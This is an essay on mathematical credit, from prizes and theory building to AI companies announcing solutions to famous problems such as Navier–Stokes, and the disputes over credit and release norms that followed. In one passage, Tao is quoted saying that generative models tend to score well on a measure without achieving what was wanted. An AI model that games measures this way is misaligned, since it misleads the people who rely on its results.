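Some items on Hilbert's list were closer to theory building. The sixth asks for axioms for parts of physics, and the last calls for further development of the calculus of variations, the study of curves and shapes that make some quantity as small as possible. Nobody can say exactly when such work is finished. The tenth, by contrast, asks for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich settled it in 1970 by completing a proof, built on work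 by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no such procedure exists.

The essay *Science, Problem Solving and Bibliometrics* objects to the emphasis on problem solving, arguing that science is theory building and that problems arise only once somebody has proposed a theory. Hilbert's tenth problem partly supports this, because nobody could prove the procedure it asked for impossible until logicians in the 1930s had defined precisely what a procedure is.

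In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. It made its first award in 2010, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He showed that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. His proof relied on the Ricci flow, an equation that smooths out a curved space much as heat spreads through metal. Richard Hamilton had introduced it in 1982 and spent two decades developing it. Perelman refused the money and said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own, but few people outside mathematics have heard of Hamilton.

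The Fields Medal adds a deadline, because winners must be under 40 at the start of the award year. It goes to at most four people every four years. A theorem can win admiration as soon as experts have checked it, but a definition that others need fifteen years to exploit may prove its value only after its inventor is too old for the medal.

Jacob Tsimerman, one of the 2026 medallists, says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that he had long made a point of not pursuing the medal. As his last chance approached, he changed his mind and gave up "fun side projects" for ones he thought would impress the judges. One was a paper with Arul Shankar that he had put off because it involved dense technical calculations. They spent several months on it and posted it in August 2025. Five months later, he learned that he had won.

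Tsimerman's account is good evidence that a prize can change what a top mathematician works on, though it does not show that the prize pulled him away from theory. He gave up working on whatever caught his interest, and his earlier work includes both problem solving and theory. In 2018 he, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe proved a conjecture that Philip Griffiths had made in the 1970s, developing a framework in the process that other mathematicians could use. Peter Sarnak, his former adviser, calls him both a problem solver and a theory builder.

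### Bessis's two papers

Bessis wrote up a theory and a solved problem at the same time, and the two had very different outcomes, which makes his career an unusually clean comparison.

The problem concerns reflections. Swapping the first two entries in a list of n numbers is a reflection, and its mirror is the set of lists that the swap leaves unchanged, which are those whose first two entries are equal. Removing the mirrors of all swaps of two entries leaves the lists whose entries are all different. If the numbers are complex, each remaining list describes n separate points in a plane. When the points move around one another and return to their starting positions, perhaps in a different order, their paths through time form a braid.

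Topologists call a space K(π,1) if its loops determine its whole shape, up to continuous deformation. In such a space, every sphere of two or more dimensions can shrink to a point. Edward Fadell and Lee Neuwirth proved in the early 1960s that removing the mirrors of the swaps leaves a space with this property. The K(π,1) conjecture extends the claim to every finite group generated by complex reflections. By the time Bessis began working on it, other mathematicians had proved it for all but six exceptional groups.

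Five of the six are "well-generated", which means that n reflections are enough to generate a group acting on n-dimensional space. Bessis's 2004 preprint, *Topology of complex reflection arrangements*, proved the conjecture for all such groups. That left G31, which acts on four-dimensional space but needs at least five reflections. G31 consists of the elements of a larger, well-generated group that commute with one particular element of order four. Bessis wanted to adapt his argument for the larger group by keeping only what the symmetry given by that element leaves fixed, but the symmetry did not preserve the algebraic structure on which his argument depended.

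That structure is called a Garside structure, after Frank Garside, who studied braids in the 1960s. It consists of a set of basic elements that generate all the others, and a special element that every basic element divides. Bessis solved the problem by subdividing this structure. A circle with three evenly spaced marks shows how this helps. A third of a turn moves every mark onto another mark, but a sixth of a turn does not. With another mark halfway between each pair, a sixth of a turn works too, although the circle itself has not changed.

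Subdividing a Garside structure requires a more general setting, a category. Its elements are arrows between objects, and two arrows can be multiplied only if one ends where the other begins. The usual setting, where any two elements can be multiplied, is the special case of a single object, and subdividing adds objects. Definition 2.4 of *Garside categories* extends Garside structures to categories, and Definition 9.3, in the section on subdivision, supplies what Bessis calls the magic ingredient. With enough subdivision, the awkward symmetry becomes a harmless rearrangement, and the part it leaves fixed is again a Garside category. That let Bessis prove the conjecture for G31.

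Bessis posted *Garside categories* in October 2006. According to a note on its first page, some details and proofs are missing. He considered the missing parts easy, a giant find-and-replace through a dozen or so classical papers, but writing them out would have taken hundreds of pages. He never submitted the preprint to a journal. Other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and five of them wrote a 700-page book on Garside theory that supplies much of what he left out.

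*Finite complex reflection arrangements are K(π,1)*, the paper that solved the problem, also appeared as a preprint that month. Bessis says in a postscript that he submitted it in April 2007 and that no referee could get through the original version of the section on G31. For years the only sign that anybody believed the proof was two letters from Pierre Deligne, a Fields Medallist who had settled a large part of the conjecture in the 1970s. A careful referee's report restarted the review in 2012. Bessis had left academia by then and revised the paper at weekends. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, published it in 2015.

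Bessis writes that this paper permanently raised his status as a mathematician. He calls the man who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the much better mathematician who wrote the two definitions. The paper partly supports him, since it traces the true explanation of its last step to the preprint's theorems. But he may undervalue the solver's work. The argument for five of the six open groups did not need the new definitions. The problem also gave the theory its first success, the K(π,1) proof, which the preprint presents as the main application of its methods so far.

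Anyone in the field could see at once that the conjecture Bessis proved mattered, but his proof took more than eight years to reach print. Because the paper solved a known problem, people had a reason to persist with it even when they could not follow it. Bessis also put the solution first in his own work. He says that sacrificing the more innovative preprint let him concentrate on the more tedious paper that solved the problem.

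### A model of divided time

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic account of what happens when one person does two jobs and the boss can measure only one of them. It begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. The paper shows that the critics could be right and that a fixed wage can be the best contract. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for attention.

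A toy version with invented numbers shows how this might work in mathematics. It leaves out risk and measurement error, which are both in the original model. A mathematician spends a fraction p of her working time on problems and the rest, t, on theory, so p + t = 1. The credit she receives is

a√p + b√t

where a and b are the rates at which committees reward the two kinds of work. The square roots represent diminishing returns: four times as many hours produce twice as much credit. She does best when a little more time would bring the same extra credit on either side. An extra moment brings credit at the rate a/(2√p) on problems and b/(2√t) on theory. Setting these equal gives

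p/t = (a/b)²

Suppose the two kinds of work are equally valuable to mathematics, but committees see the full value of a solved problem and only half the value of a theory. Then a = 1 and b = 0.5, so p/t = 4, and she spends 80 per cent of her time on problems, although an even split would be best for mathematics. The table also shows the case where committees see all of a theory's value and the case where they see only a quarter of it.

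| Share of theory's value that committees see | Time on problems | Time on theory | Total value, with the best split as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Half | 80% | 20% | 95 |
| A quarter | 94% | 6% | 86 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, a modest bias in what committees can see causes a large shift in how people spend their time. Total value falls much less, by only 5 per cent in the middle row, because the first hours on either task are the most productive. But the mathematician in that row produces 37 per cent less theory than she would with an even split, and the model does not include the later problems that the missing theory would have made easier.

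The rate b is probably lowest at the start of a career, because someone who needs a job in three years gets little from a definition that others will appreciate in ten. A professor with a permanent post can wait longer for recognition.

Rewarding the neglected task more or the competing task less can correct the bias, and Holmstrom (2018) includes both remedies in the slides of his Nobel lecture. Only the ratio a/b matters in the toy model, so cutting the reward for problems to 0.5 restores the even split just as well as raising the reward for theory to 1. By the same logic, if readily available machine proofs lower the credit for solving a problem, people will spend more of their time on theory.

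Universities have long used a mild form of the second remedy. A tenured mathematician's salary hardly depends on their latest theorem, and Barak notes that their employers exercise little direct oversight. He is thankful that the evaluation of researchers is so inefficient, because this lets other kinds of contribution survive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. This would suit mathematics badly, because their model assumes that the two kinds of task compete for attention. In Bessis's case, work on a problem produced the theory, as it did in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When solving a problem also produces theory, a system that rewards only solutions does less damage than the table suggests. It does the most damage to theories that aren't closely connected to a famous problem.

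### Prizewinners and honoured theorists

In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal with similarly brilliant contenders. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less and spent more time on unfamiliar topics. This is roughly what one would expect if the pursuit of credit had been shaping their choices, since people with secure reputations are freer to take on slow and risky work. But the study does not separate problem solving from theory building, and the winners may have turned to unfamiliar topics to find new problems. They may also have published less because fame brought other duties.

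The other study, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021), covers all the sciences. It matched topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics whose researchers had not. In the five to ten years after a prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers and attracted 37 per cent more newcomers. Extra funding did not account for the difference. Matching cannot rule out that juries are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. If prizes do cause growth, a prize for a theory could be especially useful, because newcomers find out what its definitions are good for. But growth was greater when the prize rewarded recent research, and prizes for theories often come late.

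Some theory builders have nevertheless won the highest honours. The best example is Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry on new foundations and received the Fields Medal in 1966, mainly for new concepts. But he had already used his ideas to prove a broad generalisation of the classical Riemann–Roch theorem. He also aimed to prove the Weil conjectures, famous problems about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. His former student Deligne proved the last and hardest of them in 1974 and received the Fields Medal in 1978.

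Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018 at age 30, introduced perfectoid spaces in his doctoral thesis and used them there to prove new cases of a conjecture that Deligne had posed around 1970. Mathematicians could therefore see right away that the definition was useful.

In January 1967, Robert Langlands, aged 30, wrote a letter to André Weil proposing connections between number theory and the study of symmetry. These ideas grew into the Langlands programme, which includes the modularity of elliptic curves that Wiles needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. Langlands never won a Fields Medal, but Laurent Lafforgue won one in 2002 and Ngô Bảo Châu another in 2010, both for proving parts of the programme. Langlands received the Abel Prize, which has no age limit, in 2018, 51 years after his letter. His peers recognised his work much earlier, however. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton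 made him a professor in 1972, when most of what he had proposed was still unproved.

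## Why AI companies go after famous problems

A solved problem impresses people who cannot follow the proof, which is why hiring committees relied on it. AI companies need to impress such people too, including customers and investors. They also use famous problems to find out how good their newest models are.

### A test that does not wear out

Developers usually test a model on questions with known answers. The answers tend to get onto the internet, where they may end up in the next model's training data, and eventually every good model scores close to full marks. Models have outgrown mathematics tests quickly. In OpenAI's podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?*, the speakers call mathematics "the perfect benchmark" for watching a model improve, and recall that results went from almost laughable to Olympiad level in a few years.

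The International Mathematical Olympiad asks school pupils for written proofs that can run to several pages. According to Scientific American, AI systems failed badly at such problems until 2025. By February 2026 OpenAI was trying its models on the First Proof lemmas. OpenAI said that these lemmas, unlike competition problems, require complete arguments in specialised fields, but that it is hard to tell whether an answer is right without experts.

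Open problems are good tests of AI because no model can have memorised the answers and there is always a harder problem to try. Famous problems are better tests because specialists would know if anyone had already solved one, such as the Riemann hypothesis, while an obscure question may have a forgotten solution, as some of the Erdős problems did. If the proof is written in Lean, a sceptic can also check it without trusting the company.

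Open problems are also a poor measure because each can be used only once and companies seldom publish their failures. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* suggests a fairer test, which would use a list of problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

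Famous problems bring AI companies publicity. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the unit distance problem as both simple to explain and mathematically deep, which makes it easy to promote. On its website, OpenAI displays the combinatorialist Noga Alon's praise for the result just above an offer of free ChatGPT access for researchers. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it presented new results on old problems in half a dozen fields, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google had been reporting mathematical advances too. Few outsiders can compare the three companies' results, but many have heard of the Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes.

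OpenAI has been fairly open about its reasons. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announced its most famous result, the company says that its goal is to report its models' progress and that the world should know what to expect from the next ones.

Mathematicians want the answers too, but many of them also want to do the work. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) recalls that Stefaan Vaes, receiving a prize from the Queen of Belgium, told her that mathematicians choose their profession because they like it. Deligne said he chose research when he learned that one could earn a living by playing. Yuen had spent a couple of years of graduate school on the question about quantum parallel repetition that OpenAI's model settled in August, and it was some of the work he was proudest of. He admired the August results and had mixed feelings about them. A company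 has most of what it wants from a problem once it can announce a correct proof, but that announcement ends a line of work for someone like Yuen.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. Such a point is called a singularity, or blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would show where the equations stop describing fluids.

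The Clay Mathematics Institute's official version of the problem has four statements, and a proof of any one of them wins the prize. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force acting on it always moves smoothly, either in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under statements C and D, some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in those same two settings. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force stirs a fluid that is initially at rest into a vortex, which spirals inward and grows longer and thinner while its energy stays finite. The proof leaves A and B undecided because it does not cover a fluid without an outside force.

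The force makes the problem easier to approach. The equation can be rearranged as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

A mathematician can therefore write down a motion with a singularity and calculate the force that would produce it. But the terms on the right grow without limit as the speed does, so the force usually does too. The force can be smooth only if these enormous terms cancel almost exactly.

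Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years on this approach. Most of their colleagues were using computers to simulate a possible blow-up and then bounding the errors. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa introduced a method in his 2021 dissertation that needed no computer. It stacks infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a cascade that has a singularity. By 2023 the pair had made the method work for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But the smooth forces combined into a rough one, which the prize problem does not allow.

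OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they assigned groups of agents to all the open ones and some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others C and D. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours, proving that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new proof, and used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

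The successful group contained about 10,000 agents. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check the proof in Lean. The whole effort used 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes work alone. OpenAI spent more than the prize is worth and does not intend to claim it.

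### The rumour and the dispute

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Scientific American reports that about a year earlier they had begun using language models to pursue the Madrid pair's approach. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) describes a private collaboration that used Claude, Codex and other models and that neither employer officially backed. On 15 August they obtained a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had a proof verified in Lean.

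They wanted to turn the machine's argument into a readable paper before publishing. When they learned that word had reached OpenAI, they released what they had just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler write-up, which he called "AI slop".

Both sides agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort, and OpenAI recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for the Euler equations with a force. Because the pair had used OpenAI's tools, Buckmaster raised the possibility in a statement, without asserting it, that their work had reached the company's researchers or models. OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of the work before publication and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products helped to improve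 its models, but considers this unlikely.

OpenAI could have found its route without a leak. The company tried all four statements, and its agents could read a cached copy of the internet, which may well have included the Madrid papers. OpenAI's manuscript cites that line of work. Its result for the Euler equations also differs from the pair's because it needs no force. This evidence does not rule out that the pair's data played a part, and outsiders cannot inspect what went into the model.

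The accounts of the private conversations also conflict. Buckmaster says he wrote to an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, and that OpenAI asked for details and offered computing resources. The two sides spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck gives a different account. OpenAI says it approached the pair once its own proof was complete, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It says it offered to publish at the same time, to recognise their priority in a joint announcement, and to show them its prompts and later the proof. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations.

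There is much less disagreement that the solution owes a lot to work done in Madrid. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also names Fan Zheng among those whose strategy the solution closely follows. They had built the method and somebody else took the last step, as happened with Hamilton and Perelman. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do it themselves.

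### Reasons to keep a problem private

Even if OpenAI's account is right in every detail, it should worry anyone with a half-finished project. By that account, the company committed thousands of agents after hearing that somebody else had succeeded, without seeing a proof. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that promising problems had become the scarce resource, because AI had made so many problems easy in the areas it could reach. He thought people might now have an incentive to stop sharing research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

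Such an incentive could arise in the following example, where the numbers are invented. Suppose a mathematician working alone has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out her plan for solving a problem. If she publishes the plan, collaborators join her and the chance rises to 60 per cent, provided nobody else finishes first. When the risk of being overtaken is 10 per cent, publishing gives her a 54 per cent chance of getting the credit (0.6 × 0.9), so she publishes. When the risk is 50 per cent, publishing gives her only a 30 per cent chance, so she does better to keep quiet. Keeping quiet becomes the better choice for her once the risk passes one in three. But even at a risk of 50 per cent, publishing is better for mathematics, because it raises the chance that someone solves the problem from 40 to 80 per cent.

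The danger no longer comes only from companies with secret models. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a professor at Ohio State University, describes how anyone can paste an open problem into a chatbot, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. Anderson calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Anderson's title comes from a Liu Cixin novel in which civilisations hide because any that reveals itself is destroyed. Hoel (2026) had already applied the same image to scientists, writers and mathematicians in *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

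These are warnings, and there is still little evidence that people have begun to hide their problems. In the best-documented case, Buckmaster and Alpöge were working privately before the rumour spread. The leak made them publish earlier than they wanted and in a worse form, so it did not make them more secretive. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, says withdrawal is in vogue among many mathematicians, but he means refusing to help shape mathematical AI, and he gives no figures. Comparing how many open-problem lists mathematicians posted before and after September would give better evidence.

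Someone who only wants to know the answer to a question probably has more reason than ever to publish it, while someone who hopes to build a career on the answer has less. Secrecy matters most for precise conjectures, because a machine can resolve those unaided, and less for loose ideas about how an area might be reorganised. Keeping a plan private may also mean keeping it out of a chatbot. Axios identified the core question as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

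### Rules for releasing results

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists warned that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics. On 29 September, an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gave more detailed advice. After OpenAI announced that it had many results without giving details, the group had asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received over 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) makes recommendations that a clear plurality of the respondents supported. Because the respondents were self-selected, the replies reflect what the most concerned mathematicians want, which may differ from what most mathematicians want.

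The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Since the companies are doing it anyway, it recommends that they release significant results as soon as possible, take responsibility for making sure people understand them, and help pay for that work. It wants mathematicians to lead the effort and existing nonprofits to distribute the money. The detailed rules cover proofs that nobody yet understands. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, the usual customs of a preprint, peer review and talks apply.

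A week later OpenAI published its 722 papers on 372 problems. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations. OpenAI followed some of those recommendations much more closely than others.

| The group's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it explored community-hosted alternatives |
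| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten of the 372 results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Estimates in ChatGPT Pro usage, about three hours on average |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics showing about 4,000 problems attempted |
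| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Better citations promised for future releases |

OpenAI reported results on about 9 per cent of the problems it had tried, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement, as Leech and colleagues point out. Disclosing the failures was an improvement on the August release, which gave no such figure. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The most striking result, the proof about zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours of computing, Leech and colleagues note.

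The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) opens with Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, saying that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal". Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments within days. In one, Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of systems that mix over time. He found the trick, and two papers that had developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. His case shows how publishing methods benefits mathematics, and why an author might hesitate to publish them.

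On 26 October OpenAI changed its approach again. Besides the proof of local smoothing, it announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false and that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. The hypothesis is a standard assumption in computer science that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI says its outside experts recommended a different release strategy for each result. This is closer to the group's principle that mathematicians should lead the work of understanding, although the company still chose the problems and the experts.

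### The companies' case

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that putting a human author's name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work. OpenAI's staff therefore prepared the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness without claiming the ideas. Critics of the August release complained that the papers failed to credit the people whose ideas they used. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* judged the model far behind humans in academic rigour. Disclaiming authorship does not answer the complaint about credit, because readers still need to know where the ideas came from.

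OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) also says that the benefits of advanced AI should not be concentrated in a few companies. In November OpenAI expanded its programme for academic researchers to offer up to 200,000 of them free use of ChatGPT. Its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* adds that by default it does not train models on data shared through the programme, which partly addresses the worry that Buckmaster's case raised. The programme does not remove the head start, however, because the models behind the September and October results were internal when they solved those problems. The European Mathematical Society called this a major problem for equal opportunity in science.

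Hofer, a professor emeritus at the Institute for Advanced Study, wants mathematicians to respond by taking part. If they withdraw, he argues, companies, engineers and government agencies will decide what mathematical AI is for and may invite mathematicians only to check the results.

The hardest disagreement is about testing. OpenAI says that it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists and release them responsibly. That is a good reason to test models on mathematics, but a weaker reason to test them on problems that other people are working on. First Proof's unpublished lemmas let a company measure a model without taking over anyone's project, but one system solved nine of the ten lemmas in October. As questions with known answers become too easy, companies that want to measure their best models have more reason to turn to open problems.

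## What cheap proofs do to the reward for solving problems

As AI companies settle more open problems, each solution stands out less. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao described a move from proof scarcity, where correct proofs of hard results are rare and take expert human work, to proof abundance, where they are plentiful and easy to produce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) observes that mathematicians designed their journals, hiring criteria, prizes and priority rule on the assumption that proofs would stay scarce.

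### Proof abundance

Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October lecture at Caltech, explains why AI companies concentrated on mathematics ahead of most other subjects. Machines can check proofs, proofs need no laboratory or data from the outside world, and much of the literature a solver needs is already digital.

Tao says that most problems at the frontier remain open even after massive spending on computing. But mathematicians compete with one another for jobs, so a solution on a CV counts for less as soon as many more candidates have one.

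Mathematics papers are multiplying. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, counted those posted each month on arXiv, the server where researchers share work before publication. Leaving out papers also listed under computer science, he found 3,945 in September 2025 and 8,203 in September 2026. Until February 2026, each month's count was about 15 per cent higher than a year earlier. The increase reached 46 per cent in June and 108 per cent in September.

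People cannot absorb results at that rate. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them, and even the well-written papers to overwhelm volunteer journal referees. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, reports that automated submissions have already led several journals to stop evaluating new manuscripts, citing the editorial board of one, *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*.

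### Why a solution stops being a good proxy

Bessis had defended solved problems as a proxy for new ideas. Tao thinks they were also a proxy for much else that mathematicians want, such as understanding the world, building a community and training students. Somebody who solved a hard problem often invented a technique to do it. Other people adopted it, students learned it, and eventually it proved useful elsewhere.

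Tao, like Collas, invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem. A generative model optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding ways to score well on a measure without achieving what people wanted to measure. AI companies also earn money from results they can quote.

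Even if every AI proof were correct, solving a named problem would become weaker evidence of originality for a hiring committee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 100 candidates have had an original idea. Before AI, five of those ten have solved a named problem, and so has one of the other 90. A committee that picks a solver at random gets someone original five times out of six. With AI, eight of the ten have solved a named problem, and so have 45 of the other 90. Only eight of the 53 solvers, or 15 per cent, are original, compared with 10 per cent of all candidates. Mathematics has nearly nine times as many solutions, but the committee can infer almost nothing about a candidate's originality from any of them.

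Proof may have become central to mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes this argument and adds that mathematicians probably never thought proof was the whole value of their subject. On this account, proving a theorem also showed that the solver's intuition was sound, which a machine's proof does not show about the person who asked for it.

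Lehalle, a mathematician at the École Polytechnique, compares the situation to a paradox about financial markets that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather it, and then prices could not reflect it. Similarly, if proofs took no effort, nobody would have an incentive to prove anything unless people first chose which problems were worth posing.

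He adds that most papers answer a question that the author chose and had to persuade referees was worth asking, rather than one that the whole community had declared important. Most of the discussion of one of his own papers was about whether to split it in two, and nobody questioned the proofs. He thinks such papers will be harder for AI systems to imitate than a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, whose importance nobody has to argue for. If he is right, abundant proofs will reduce the reward for named problems more than the reward for ordinary papers.

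### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself, Deligne, Scholze and Ngô, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks for measuring how well mathematicians understand their subject. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other people then discussed and simplified the solution until, ideally, it could go into a textbook. AI companies now use the same problems as a benchmark, and often announce solutions in a rush, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They conclude that the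 companies' goals are severely misaligned with those of mathematicians.

The medallists think AI could improve and speed up genuine study, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, doubts this last claim and objects that the medallists give no argument for it. He expects AI to bring economics enormous benefits that today's economists cannot foresee, although he finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the field's main ideas in their heads.

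More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, according to M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). So many signatures in five days show that the worry is widespread, but we can't tell from them what share of mathematicians hold it, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign.

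The medallists give no example of fast solutions destroying a fertile area of research. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, comes close to giving one. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify them in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, though other mathematicians needed two more decades to close a gap. Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, calls the classification both a huge success and a failure, because interest in the subject cooled once its famous problem was solved. Rich questions remained, such as John Conway's question of why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all.

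Calegari gives no figures for the cooling, and AI played no part in it. If he is right about the cause, a field suffers when mathematicians treat its best-known problem as its purpose, whether people or AI solve that problem. AI could harm many fields this way at once. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a medallist who signed the declaration and works on percolation, the study of random networks, found that OpenAI claimed in its October release to have solved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had expected a few of them: "Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance."

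Calegari advises such fields to go back and explore the paths that the machine proofs skipped, and he wants universities to reward this work when they hire. He compares the central problems of an area to the boundary of what its members understand. He says that solving every problem in the Langlands programme would not have finished number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

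### Objections from other mathematicians

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration, including that mathematics faces a crisis. He declined to sign mainly because of the sentence about tools and proxies. He still thinks, as in his essay on the two cultures, that some mathematicians care most about solving problems and others about understanding. He worries that readers will conclude from the declaration that only those who put understanding first are right, and that a large share of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

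His objection also points to a loss that the proxy argument leaves out. The argument explains what committees and mathematics lose when a solution no longer implies an insight, but a problem-solver more directly loses the chance to solve the problem herself. Gowers has had a related experience. His group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them, and language models now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights. He still thinks the study is worthwhile, but says that one of its main motivations has disappeared.

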